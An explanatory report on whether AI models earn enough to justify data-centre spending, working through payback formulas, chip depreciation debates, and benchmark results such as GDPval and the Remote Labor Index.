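# Are today's AI models useful enough to justify the money invested in AI?

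## What does it mean to say that AI models are already "good enough"?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to produce text, including answers to questions, summaries, computer code and, increasingly, finished office work. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are the best-known products of this kind. They run on specialised chips in large data centres. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) estimates that six American technology companies have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024. The companies' investors expect that money back with a profit.

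Optimists often say that AI models are already "good enough", but the phrase doesn't specify for what. A model may save an accountant an hour a week and still earn too little to pay for the chips it runs on. How much of the value of that hour reaches the company that bought the chips depends on who sells what to whom in between.

### Who buys what from whom

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy staff paper, divides the companies that supply AI into hardware vendors, cloud providers and AI labs. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips. Factories such as TSMC's in Taiwan make the chips, and firms like Dell build them into servers. The largest builders of data centres are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing capacity and together hold about 65% of the world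 cloud market, while Meta's data centres mainly serve its own products. AI labs train the most capable models, and several of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, buy most of their computing from cloud providers.

| Seller | Buyer | What the buyer gets | How the buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Cloud giants and other data-centre owners | Hardware | Mostly up front |
| Cloud providers | AI labs and other companies | Computing time | Per chip per hour, or a contract with a minimum spend |
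| AI labs | Software companies, and firms automating their own work | Access to a model | Per million tokens (a token is a small unit of text, roughly a word) |
| AI labs and cloud giants | Office workers and consumers | A finished product such as a chatbot | A monthly or yearly subscription per user |

AI labs use data centres for training and inference. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces. Inference is running the finished model for users. A lab pays for training before it has sold anything, and that cost doesn't depend on how many customers the model later gets, while the cost of inference grows with every question a user asks.

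The groups overlap a good deal. Google helps design its own chips, owns data centres, trains the Gemini models and sells them to the public. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) classifies OpenAI as a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot operator. Companies in the chain also invest in one another. Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers. Some of these deals are circular, in that a chip maker or cloud giant takes a stake in a lab and the lab commits to buying chips or computing from that investor. Quartz (2026) reported a warning from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, that companies often disclose the terms of such arrangements poorly.

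Circular deals make AI revenue hard to interpret. When a lab pays its cloud provider with money the provider has just invested in it, the provider books a sale even though nobody outside the industry has bought anything. Only end customers bring in new money, and they have committed to spend the least. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes its suppliers billions while its customers can leave at any time. Fortune (2026) reported that the BIS expects revenue to fall at once for builders, chip makers, AI labs and their lenders if the cloud giants slow their building.

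### Overpriced shares and overbuilt data centres

Economists use "bubble" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where it means any price that has risen fast. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) writes the price of an asset as P = F + B. F is the fundamental value, which is all the cash the asset will pay its owner in the future, discounted because money later is worth less than money today. B is the bubble, the part of the price that buyers pay because they hope to sell the asset for more.

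People also speak of a bubble when companies build too much, which is a different mistake from paying too much for shares. Suppose a large cloud company fills every data centre it builds and earns a normal return on each, but investors pay a price for its shares that only twice the profit would justify. Those investors lose money, even though the data centres were worth building. If instead the shares are cheap but half the data centres stand empty, the company and its lenders have wasted money that no change in the share price can recover.

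Evidence that AI shares are overpriced is weak evidence that companies are building too much, and vice versa. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026) applies statistical tests for runaway growth to the share prices of technology and chip companies, which would not directly reflect an empty data centre. *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) cites a Bank of America survey about building, in which a record net 38% of fund managers thought in November 2026 that companies were overinvesting in AI. Even for shares alone, it is hard to tell whether they are overpriced, because nobody can observe their fundamental value (F). An analyst who calls a share overpriced may have underestimated the company's growth. Wang and Chen therefore judge each layer of the industry separately. As of May 2026, they saw bubble-like pricing in privately held AI labs, low-profit application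 companies and speculative data-centre projects, but much firmer support from actual earnings for the largest listed infrastructure firms.

Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos has called AI an "industrial bubble" (quoted in Thompson, 2025, *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*), in contrast to banking bubbles, which do wider damage when they burst. That contrast has since weakened, because companies have shifted from paying for data centres out of earnings to paying with debt, much of it from private lenders. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, describes this shift but still rates the risk to the financial system as moderate.

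### When a model pays for its user

"Good enough" has a fairly exact meaning for a single task: using the model, with checking and repair included, costs less than doing the task another way to the same standard. Suppose a person can do the task for h. A model run costs c, checking its result costs r, and the result passes the check with probability p. If it fails, the person does the task from scratch. Trying the model first then costs, on average,

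c + r + (1 − p) × h.

This is less than h exactly when

c + r < p × h.

Suppose a task costs $50 to do by hand, while a model can attempt it for 10 cents and checking the result costs $10. If people redo the failed tasks by hand, using the model saves money once a little over 20% of its results pass, because the $10.10 spent on each attempt is then less than the average saving on manual work. A model that fails three times in four is therefore already worth trying. At a pass rate of 50%, the average cost per task falls to $35.10, a saving of $14.90.

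The model's price hardly affects the threshold here. Making the model free would lower it from 20.2% to 20%, while cutting the cost of checking from $10 to $5 would lower it to about 10%. For work of this kind, a tool that makes errors easy to spot can help the customer more than a cheaper model.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, provides real numbers for the same formula. It collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same field compared unlabelled work by a model and a human. An average task took a person 404 minutes, worth $361 at median wages, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86. A model therefore had to win about 24% of the comparisons to break even. The dollar amounts below are calculated from the paper's published win rates and cost ratios for four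 OpenAI models.

| Model | Share of comparisons won | Cost of the model run | Average total cost | Saving against $361 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | $402 | −$41 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | $342 | $19 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | $321 | $40 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | $307 | $54 |

GPT-4o was cheap and impressive, but using it on these tasks wasted a professional's time. GPT-5 saved money even though it lost most of its comparisons with human work. Both results depend on a strict standard, under which a model's work counted only if the expert preferred it to the human's. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing attempts, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", and they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic. A buyer willing to accept anything better than bad would have accepted roughly four in five of GPT-5's results and saved about $200 a task, but the work would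 have been of a lower standard. The tasks also came with unusually complete instructions, so nobody had to ask a colleague what the client wanted. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions down.

The formula has weak spots of its own, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works through several. As long as a person reviews everything, review time limits the gain: 109 minutes out of 404 means that even a perfect, instantaneous model could make this work at most 3.7 times faster. In the other direction, the formula overstates the cost of failure, because many failed drafts need a small correction and not a fresh start. The hardest cost to see is the error that slips past the reviewer and lands on someone else later. If using the model lets through extra errors at a rate e, and each costs k to put right, the condition becomes

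c + r + e × k < p × h.

In the $50 example, with half the results passing and two extra errors per hundred tasks, the model stops saving money once an error costs more than $745. A wrong colour on a slide would cost much less than that and a wrong figure in a company's accounts much more, so the same model can be good enough for one office and not for another. Dropping the check altogether saves more, but a company needs a lot of evidence to justify it. Lijo calculates that to show with 95% confidence that a model errs less than 0.85% of the time, a company must audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

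### Four amounts of money

A model can be more than good enough and still earn its maker very little. People arguing about AI investment often conflate value to society, savings for customers, revenue for sellers and returns for investors, which can differ enormously.

The formula measures the customer's savings. In the GPT-5 case the customer saved $54 a task, and the seller's revenue was 76 cents. The customer would have saved money at any price below p × h − r, about $55. The model's quality sets that upper limit. How far below that limit the price settles depends on how many rivals offer something similar.

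Savings may also not reach the customer who pays. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much to hand to an AI system and how carefully to check it. A rational worker may check less than the employer would like, because the worker saves the effort while the employer bears more of the losses from mistakes. AI labs can also earn revenue without saving their customers anything. Stringham, who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, sees many budgets driven by fear of falling behind, and those companies pay for subscriptions whether or not anyone there works faster.

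Value to society also includes lower prices for the customer's own clients, minus the losses of people who act on uncaught errors. Some potential value is never realized because users don't get as much out of models as they could, a gap that OpenAI calls the capability overhang.

An investor's return also depends on the price they paid. Suppose an AI lab will earn a steady profit of $10 billion a year after all its costs, and investors want 10% a year on their money. The lab is then worth $100 billion. With equally good models in both cases, someone who bought the whole lab for $50 billion has doubled their money, while someone who bought it for $500 billion has lost four-fifths of theirs.

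### Three claims about the investment

Some people argue that today's models are already useful enough to repay the investment. Carpinelli and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install. Cloud providers charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one, and running it costs about $0.2 million. At those prices, a fully rented rack pays for itself in about a year. However, this calculation covers only the cloud provider's returns. Part of the rent comes from AI labs spending their investors' money, and the rack stays profitable only while the labs can find customers of their own.

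The opposing claim is that the investment can pay off only if models become much better. Collins (2026), in *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*, argues that earning back the cost of the infrastructure might require replacing 250 million jobs. Another argument is that each lab needs better models to keep up with its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus that Anthropic filed ahead of its share sale as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Every lab could be in this position even if today's models would repay the industry as a whole, since customers would leave whichever lab stopped improving first.

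A third claim is that useful models are necessary to justify the investment but not sufficient, because the revenue may come late or go to someone else. Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, doubts that money will derail AI. Bernstein and Cummings think it may, because of timing. Technology companies expect an AI chip to earn revenue for five or six years. Electricity, by contrast, took 30 years to grow from 5% of mechanical power in 1900 to 80%, partly because factory owners had to rearrange their floors to benefit from it. An office could find in 2026 that a model passes the test on most of its paperwork and still need until 2035 to reorganise around it. By then the large cloud companies will have written off every chip they are buying now.

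## How much revenue would the spending have to bring in?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Capex is spending on assets that last for years, here mostly data centres, chips and power supply. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much the companies expect to spend over the whole year.

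| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Microsoft's forecast had reached $175 billion in July but fell because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly". Alphabet had also signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars together in 2027. Wall Street analysts expect much the same. In Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, spending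 by the largest data-centre operators rises from $416 billion in 2025 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030.

Analysts have tended to underestimate this spending. Goldman Sachs put their average forecast for 2026 at $527 billion in December 2025, and it had risen to about $800 billion by August 2026. According to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), the cloud giants and Oracle accounted for 13% of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025. Analysts expect 52% by 2028.

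### How much of it is for AI

Companies would have spent some of this money without AI. For example, Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion on its cloud division, which also runs ordinary websites and databases. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) puts AI's share of spending by the cloud giants and Oracle at roughly 75%.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) uses a different method. It takes what the big companies spent in 2022, before the AI boom, as the normal level and counts everything above it as AI spending. Applied to Vanguard's figures of $159 billion in 2022 and $777 billion in 2026, this method puts AI's share of 2026 spending at about 80%. The cloud giants' AI spending for 2026 is then somewhere between $550 billion and $580 billion.

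Other companies also build for AI, including private firms and companies in Asia. When the Goldman economists added these, they estimated about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. Two cross-checks, one from company profits and one from trade and government data, gave nearly the same total. The midpoint of the cloud giants' forecast, $730 billion, is more than they spend on AI but less than the world spends on it. The calculation below uses that figure as an approximation. The revenue needed is proportional to spending, so $550 billion of spending would need about three-quarters as much revenue.

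### The payback calculation

The calculation works like a mortgage. Investors put up an amount K. The assets earn money for n years, their useful life, and investors want a return of r a year on whatever they haven't yet got back. The cash that the assets must produce each year, after running costs, is

C = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

For K = $730 billion, r = 10% and n = 5, C is about $193 billion. In the first year, $73 billion of that is the investors' return and the other $120 billion repays capital, leaving $610 billion outstanding. In the second year the return is $61 billion, so more of the payment repays capital. The fifth payment clears the balance. Over the five years, investors receive about $963 billion for their $730 billion.

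Customers have to pay more than that, because somebody must also pay for electricity, repairs and staff, and for the researchers and salespeople at the AI labs. If those costs take 40 cents of each dollar of sales, 60 cents remain, and

required revenue = C / 0.6 ≈ $320 billion a year.

All of it has to come from end customers, so the rent that labs pay to cloud providers doesn't count towards it.

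But companies build new data centres every year. If they spend another $730 billion next year, those data centres will need to bring in another $320 billion a year. After five years at that rate, five generations of equipment would be running at once and would need to bring in about $1.6 trillion a year in total. The total then stays level, because each new generation replaces one that has worn out. If companies instead spend the $1.1 trillion a year that analysts expect from 2027, the total would level off at about $2.4 trillion.

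| Useful life | Cash needed per year for $730 billion | Revenue needed per year at a 60% margin | Yearly revenue once $730 billion a year has built up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $294 billion | $490 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| 5 years | $193 billion | $320 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 years | $168 billion | $280 billion | $1.7 trillion |

A company that replaces its chips every three years has only three generations running at once, so it has much less computing to sell than if it kept them for five years. Each unit of computing therefore has to bring in about 50% more revenue, even though the last column seems to favour short-lived chips.

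The largest simplification is the assumption that everything wears out at the same time. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% into data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If 35% of the $730 billion lasts 20 years and the rest lasts five, required revenue falls from $320 billion to about $260 billion a year. If the rest lasts only three years, it falls from $490 billion to about $370 billion. But the buildings may not last as long as planned. Two Goldman Sachs analysts report in *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) that data centres less than two years old may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

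Other simplifications make the target too low. A data centre earns nothing during construction, and each year of waiting adds 10% to the amount that investors must get back. A one-year wait raises the required revenue from $320 billion to about $350 billion a year. Running costs have a larger effect. If they took 60 cents of each dollar of revenue instead of 40, the same data centres would need $480 billion a year.

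AI revenue is also hard to define. Some of Meta's return, for example, would appear as extra advertising sales, which nobody can cleanly separate from the sales it would have made anyway.

### Why published estimates differ so much

Published estimates of the revenue needed range from $180 billion to $2.7 trillion. They cover different amounts of spending over different periods, so a higher estimate doesn't always reflect a more pessimistic view.

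The calculation in *The 12x Bet on AI* (Tunguz, 2026) is the closest to the one above. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, starts from $431 billion of AI capex, spreads it evenly over five years and adds 5% interest on the full amount each year. At a 60% margin, he gets $180 billion of required revenue a year, or $276 billion if chips last three years. Because he charges interest on the whole sum even after most of it is repaid, his 5% is equivalent to a return of about 8%. His $180 billion is lower than the $320 billion above almost entirely because he starts from less spending.

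David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has produced the best-known estimate and updated it several times. Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, doubles Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales to cover the buildings, power and other equipment, then doubles the result so that the companies selling AI keep a 50% margin. This gives a required revenue of $1.5 trillion. Doubling the $750 billion that forecasters expected the largest companies to spend on data centres in 2026 gives the same figure.

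Cahn's figure is the revenue that one year's worth of data centres must bring in over their whole lives. Spread over five years, it is $300 billion a year, very close to the other estimate of $320 billion. Cahn includes no return to investors for the time they wait, but he allows for higher running costs, and the two differences nearly cancel out. His figure would also be the amount needed each year only if companies kept spending at the same rate. Several generations of equipment would then always be in use, and their combined sales in one year would equal what a single generation earns over its life.

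Cahn's earlier estimates mainly reflect how fast the spending grew. *AI's $200B Question* (September 2023) started from $50 billion of Nvidia sales and left out any profit for the cloud providers. The revenue required rose from $200 billion in that version to $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. Later in 2025, *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* argued that only artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as people in every area, could justify the investment companies were then proposing. In his 2026 update, Cahn sees a clearer path to revenue through AI that writes software. He also warns that the estimate based on Nvidia's sales will increasingly be too low, because companies are buying more chips from other makers and memory has become much more expensive.

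The consulting firm Bain estimates in *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) that the $500 billion a year it expects companies to need for new data centres corresponds to $2 trillion in yearly revenue. Bain based this on how much cloud providers can sustainably invest relative to their sales, not on a payback calculation. Even if companies moved all the computing they run on their own premises to the cloud and reinvested their savings from AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research, the total would fall $800 billion short.

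Bain's ratio is $4 of sales for each dollar of capex, compared with about $2.20 in the five-year case once spending has built up. The payback formula gives Bain's ratio only if running costs take two-thirds of sales. The ratio is a good guide to what a cloud company normally looks like, but a much weaker guide to the least that AI must earn, because a cloud provider's sales also pay for many things besides new data centres.

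JPMorgan's figure looks small beside this. In November 2025 its analysts calculated that a 10% return would require about $650 billion of revenue a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. In January 2026 J.P. Morgan Asset Management described this as the revenue needed for a 10% return on "current AI investments". But the original report, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* (2025), applies the figure to all the investment that the bank modelled through 2030 and requires the revenue to continue "into perpetuity".

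A target of $650 billion a year is surprisingly low. According to *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026), JPMorgan raised its forecast of global AI capex through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion in June 2026. A 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, before paying for electricity or replacement chips. That leaves $140 billion a year for those costs, but replacing $5.1 trillion of equipment every five years would cost about $1 trillion a year. The estimate seems to treat most of the investment as permanent, which is reasonable for land and power lines but not for chips.

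Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs estimated that the big technology companies would need to make more than $1 trillion of profit a year to keep investors satisfied if they spend an average of $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027 (Edwards, 2026, *AI may generate only half the profit needed to justify the investment*). At the time, analysts expected them to earn $450 billion in 2026. Snider's figure is profit, not revenue, and it includes the companies' older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping. It also assumes they must maintain the very high returns that shareholders are used to, so a company could miss his target and still earn well over 10% on its data centres.

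*How much!?!?*, a survey by the Australian fund manager Roger Montgomery, gives the largest figure, $2.7 trillion of revenue a year. It starts from a Goldman Sachs forecast that the cloud giants will invest $5.3 trillion between 2025 and 2030. With an eight-year life and a 12% return, the mortgage formula shows that this investment would need to bring in $1.07 trillion of cash a year, which takes $2.7 trillion of revenue at a 40% margin. The survey compares this with the global software industry, which sells $800 billion to $1 trillion a year. At a 60% margin, the same investment would need about $1.8 trillion of revenue a year.

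| Estimate | Spending it covers | What the spending must bring in | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunguz | $431 billion, one year | $180 billion of revenue a year | 5 years, 5% interest, 60% margin |
| Cahn | About $750 billion, one year | $1.5 trillion of revenue over the assets' lives | 50% margin, no charge for time |
| Bain | $500 billion every year | $2 trillion of revenue a year | Cloud providers' usual ratio of capex to sales |
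| JPMorgan, in Tom's Hardware | All modelled AI investment through 2030 | $650 billion of revenue a year, for ever | 10% return |
| Snider, in Edwards | $500 billion a year, 2025–2027 | Over $1 trillion of profit a year | Shareholders keep their past returns |
| Roger Montgomery | $5.3 trillion, 2025–2030 | $2.7 trillion of revenue a year | 8 years, 12% return, 40% margin |

These estimates all start from the total bill. Analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, whose work the Montgomery survey also covers, started from a single chip and got a much more favorable result. If a cloud provider rents out a current Nvidia chip for $8.50 an hour and keeps it busy 75% of the time, it earns about 31% a year on its investment. If it uses the chip to run its own model and sells the output at $1.75 per million tokens, it earns 40–50%. At $1 per million tokens, with costs unchanged, that return would fall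 to 15–20%, which is still a good investment. But like Carpinelli and colleagues' calculation for a fully rented rack, this one assumes there are enough customers, which Cahn and Bain question.

### How long a chip earns money

Lee and Greenbaum say the useful life of AI chips affects the total cost of the build-out more than any other variable. Chips account for a large share of the spending and need replacing far sooner than buildings, which last around 20 years, or power plants, which often last 25 or more. In the payback calculation, cutting the chips' assumed life from six years to three raises the revenue needed for one year's capex from $280 billion to $490 billion.

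The public argument began with accounting. A company that buys a $40,000 chip spreads the cost over the chip's expected life as depreciation, which comes to $10,000 a year over four years or $5,000 a year over eight. Alphabet generally uses six years for servers, and the cloud giants and Oracle all report lives of five to six years, according to Research Affiliates' *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* (2026). Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, says these lives are too long. He estimates that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, and so overstate their profits, according to Rajgopal's *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026).

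Burry's critics have answered him on several grounds. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) doesn't find the companies' estimates unreasonable and blames the accounting rules. Under American rules, a company doesn't have to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, even when some wear out much sooner than others. When a company changes its estimate of an asset's useful life, it adjusts depreciation only for future years.

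The second rule can make reported profits jump. Suppose a company has depreciated that $40,000 chip for two years on a four-year schedule, leaving $20,000. If it then decides the chip will last six years in total, it spreads the $20,000 over the remaining four, at $5,000 a year. A company that had assumed six years from the beginning would record $6,667 a year in depreciation for the same chip, so the company that changed its estimate would look more profitable.

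None of this changes how much cash comes in or goes out. Rajgopal, an accounting professor, points out that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough. He tried to reconstruct Meta's stock of chips from public data, partly because Meta rents none of them out, which makes its numbers easier to interpret. He wants companies to publish enough for investors to check the accounting and the return separately. For the payback calculation, only the money a chip brings in over its life matters.

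There is little doubt that the chips physically last. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud retired its last P100 chips, an old Nvidia model, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud retired the newer V100 eight years after its own. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure. The often-quoted failure rate of 9% a year is based on interruptions that Meta recorded while training a model, but most memory errors need only a restart. At one American research cluster, staff replaced six of about 1,050 chips, an annual rate of 0.36% for Nvidia's A100 and 0.82% for the later H100.

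A chip can become a poor investment while it still works perfectly, because Nvidia now releases a better one every year. The investment firm Research Affiliates bases this argument on rental prices. Renting an H100 for an hour cost nearly $8 in 2024, under $3 in late 2025, and under $1 on the open market in early 2026. Assuming that owners keep their chips busy 60% of the time and need an 8% return, the firm found that a chip earns well for three years and that its income falls below its full cost in the fourth. It therefore estimates a chip's economic life at about three years.

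The full cost in year four includes a share of the purchase price, which the owner has already paid. The chip still earns more than it costs to run, so the owner keeps it running and collects the difference. Anyone who puts three years into the payback formula assumes that all income stops after year three, which Research Affiliates doesn't claim.

It is more realistic to assume that income shrinks each year. If it fell by 30% a year over five years, the $730 billion would need to bring in about $540 billion of revenue in the first year and $130 billion in the fifth to return 10%. The first three years would repay 83% of the investment, so whether the chips last three years or five would matter much less than whether customers arrive soon after new data centres open. Zeoli similarly argues that a chip's earning power comes mostly at the beginning and that no cloud giant's depreciation schedule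 reflects this.

More recent prices support the longer lives. Lee and Greenbaum wrote in May 2026 that rents for A100s and H100s were high enough to suggest a useful life of five to six years or more. In November, Duprey's *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from what renters were paying for older chips. Older chips can take over work that doesn't need the fastest hardware, such as answering simple questions or generating training data. Some lenders have accepted the longer lives too. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) reports that lenders to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, agreed to terms that treat the chips as losing value evenly over six years.

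Limited electricity, however, could lead companies to replace chips sooner. A data centre with a fixed power supply can double its computing by replacing old chips with new ones that do twice as much per watt. Research Affiliates argues that an old chip there is a liability even if it still makes money, because it uses power that a better chip could use. How often companies replace chips for this reason depends on whether they can get enough new chips and new power connections, both of which were scarce in 2026.

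Lee and Greenbaum allow that older chips may rent for high prices only because AI labs can't get enough computing of any kind. Cape Fear Advisors expects a better test of these prices when the first big rental contracts end and customers choose whether to renew. An owner would rather rent out an installed rack for very little than leave it switched off, so the second contract could be priced far below the first. If sales of AI disappoint, rents on older chips will fall and their useful lives will shorten, so data centres will need more revenue per year just when less is coming in.

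## What routine work can current models do, and how much does it save?

Customers will spend enough on AI to pay for the data centres only if it saves them money or helps them sell more. Researchers measure the savings in two ways. Benchmarks give AI models a fixed set of tasks and compare the results with human work. Worker experiments give an AI tool to some people but not to others and compare how much they get done. Benchmarks can test a model within days of its release, but they leave out most of the workplace setting. Experiments include that setting, but they take so long that their results usually describe models that customers have since replaced.

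### Office tasks with complete instructions

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan and colleagues), the source of the earlier estimate that GPT-5 saves $54 a task, is the best-known benchmark of paid office work. It covers occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote in Excel, and in the other, a government employee has to answer a question about a savings plan by email. An expert takes over an hour to make each blind comparison between a model's work and a human's.

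Scores have risen quickly. In the original 2025 paper, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. Brand and Burnham reported 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026. A few months later, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model with a pass rate of 84.9% cuts the average cost of a $361 task to about $141, plus the price of the model run. The customer saves about $220, four times as much as with GPT-5. About $86 of the remaining $141 pays for a person to review the draft, so even a perfect model would save only about $55 more. This estimate counts ties as passes and assumes that reviewing a draft still takes as long as it did in 2025.

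Experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time, so a two-point gap between models' scores is weak evidence that one is better. Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. The strongest models of 2025 came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade but did much worse in some other sectors. They did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer.

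Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing attempts catastrophic, meaning that using them could have caused real harm, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its comparisons, so that is nearly 2% of all its results, and a reviewer who skims will eventually miss a catastrophic one.

Better instructions can raise a model's score without any change to the model, so customers who don't know how to write them get less out of it. Over half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The researchers eliminated the squares by telling it to convert its files to images and inspect them before handing them in. Together with some changes to its tools, this raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

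OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an omission noted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. For newer models, the closest substitute is GDPval-AA, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs on the public GDPval tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings of 1,760 for Claude Fable 5, 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5. These are Elo ratings, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means it would win about four comparisons in five. According to Brand and Burnham, another AI model does the judging, and the comparison includes no human work. The ratings therefore suggest that models kept improving after GPT-5.5, but they don't show how often models now match an expert.

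### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses complete jobs that freelancers had already done for paying clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 Upwork freelancers supplied the material, and reviewers kept 240 of 550 projects. The average project took a person 29 hours and cost $633, but half took under 12 hours and half cost $200 or less.

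An AI agent, a model that can use software and work through many steps on its own, receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better models account for only part of the increase, because evaluators in the newer tests also gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current model may well score higher.

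A client who tries Fable 5 first on every project avoids paying the freelancer 15.8% of the time, which saves an average of about $100 on a $633 project. The evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and a client would also have to check the result. With Opus 4.8, the client would save about $53 in fees for a model bill of up to $50. Many projects finished below these limits, so average bills were lower, but trying the model first on every project would still probably lose money or roughly break even.

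Clients could get much better results by choosing which projects to send to AI. Early successes were concentrated in sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos and advertisements, report writing, and data retrieval. In an analysis of early failures, evaluators found amateurish quality in 46% and missing or unfinished parts in 36%, and some projects had more than one problem.

Checking the work can take professional skill. One project called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI agent as the judge, after calibrating it on older models. The agent ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it accepted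 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. A company that lets one model approve another's work could also accept projects that human evaluators would reject.

### Why the same model scores 85% on one test and 6% on the other

The gap is large for every model that has taken both tests.

| Model | GDPval: share of work at least as good as the expert's | RLI: share of projects automated |
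|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 6.3% |

The instructions and marking explain little of this, because both benchmarks give the model all the information it needs at the start and use human judges to compare its work with a professional's.

The type of output matters much more. GDPval tasks mostly require text, spreadsheets and slides. RLI includes only projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, so it is full of animations, 3D models and music. A model making a 3D ring needs to check whether the prongs look right, and current models interpret images much less reliably than text. Agents in some of the tests also had to use weaker software because, as Brand and Burnham point out, programs like Photoshop don't run on the Linux computers those tests used.

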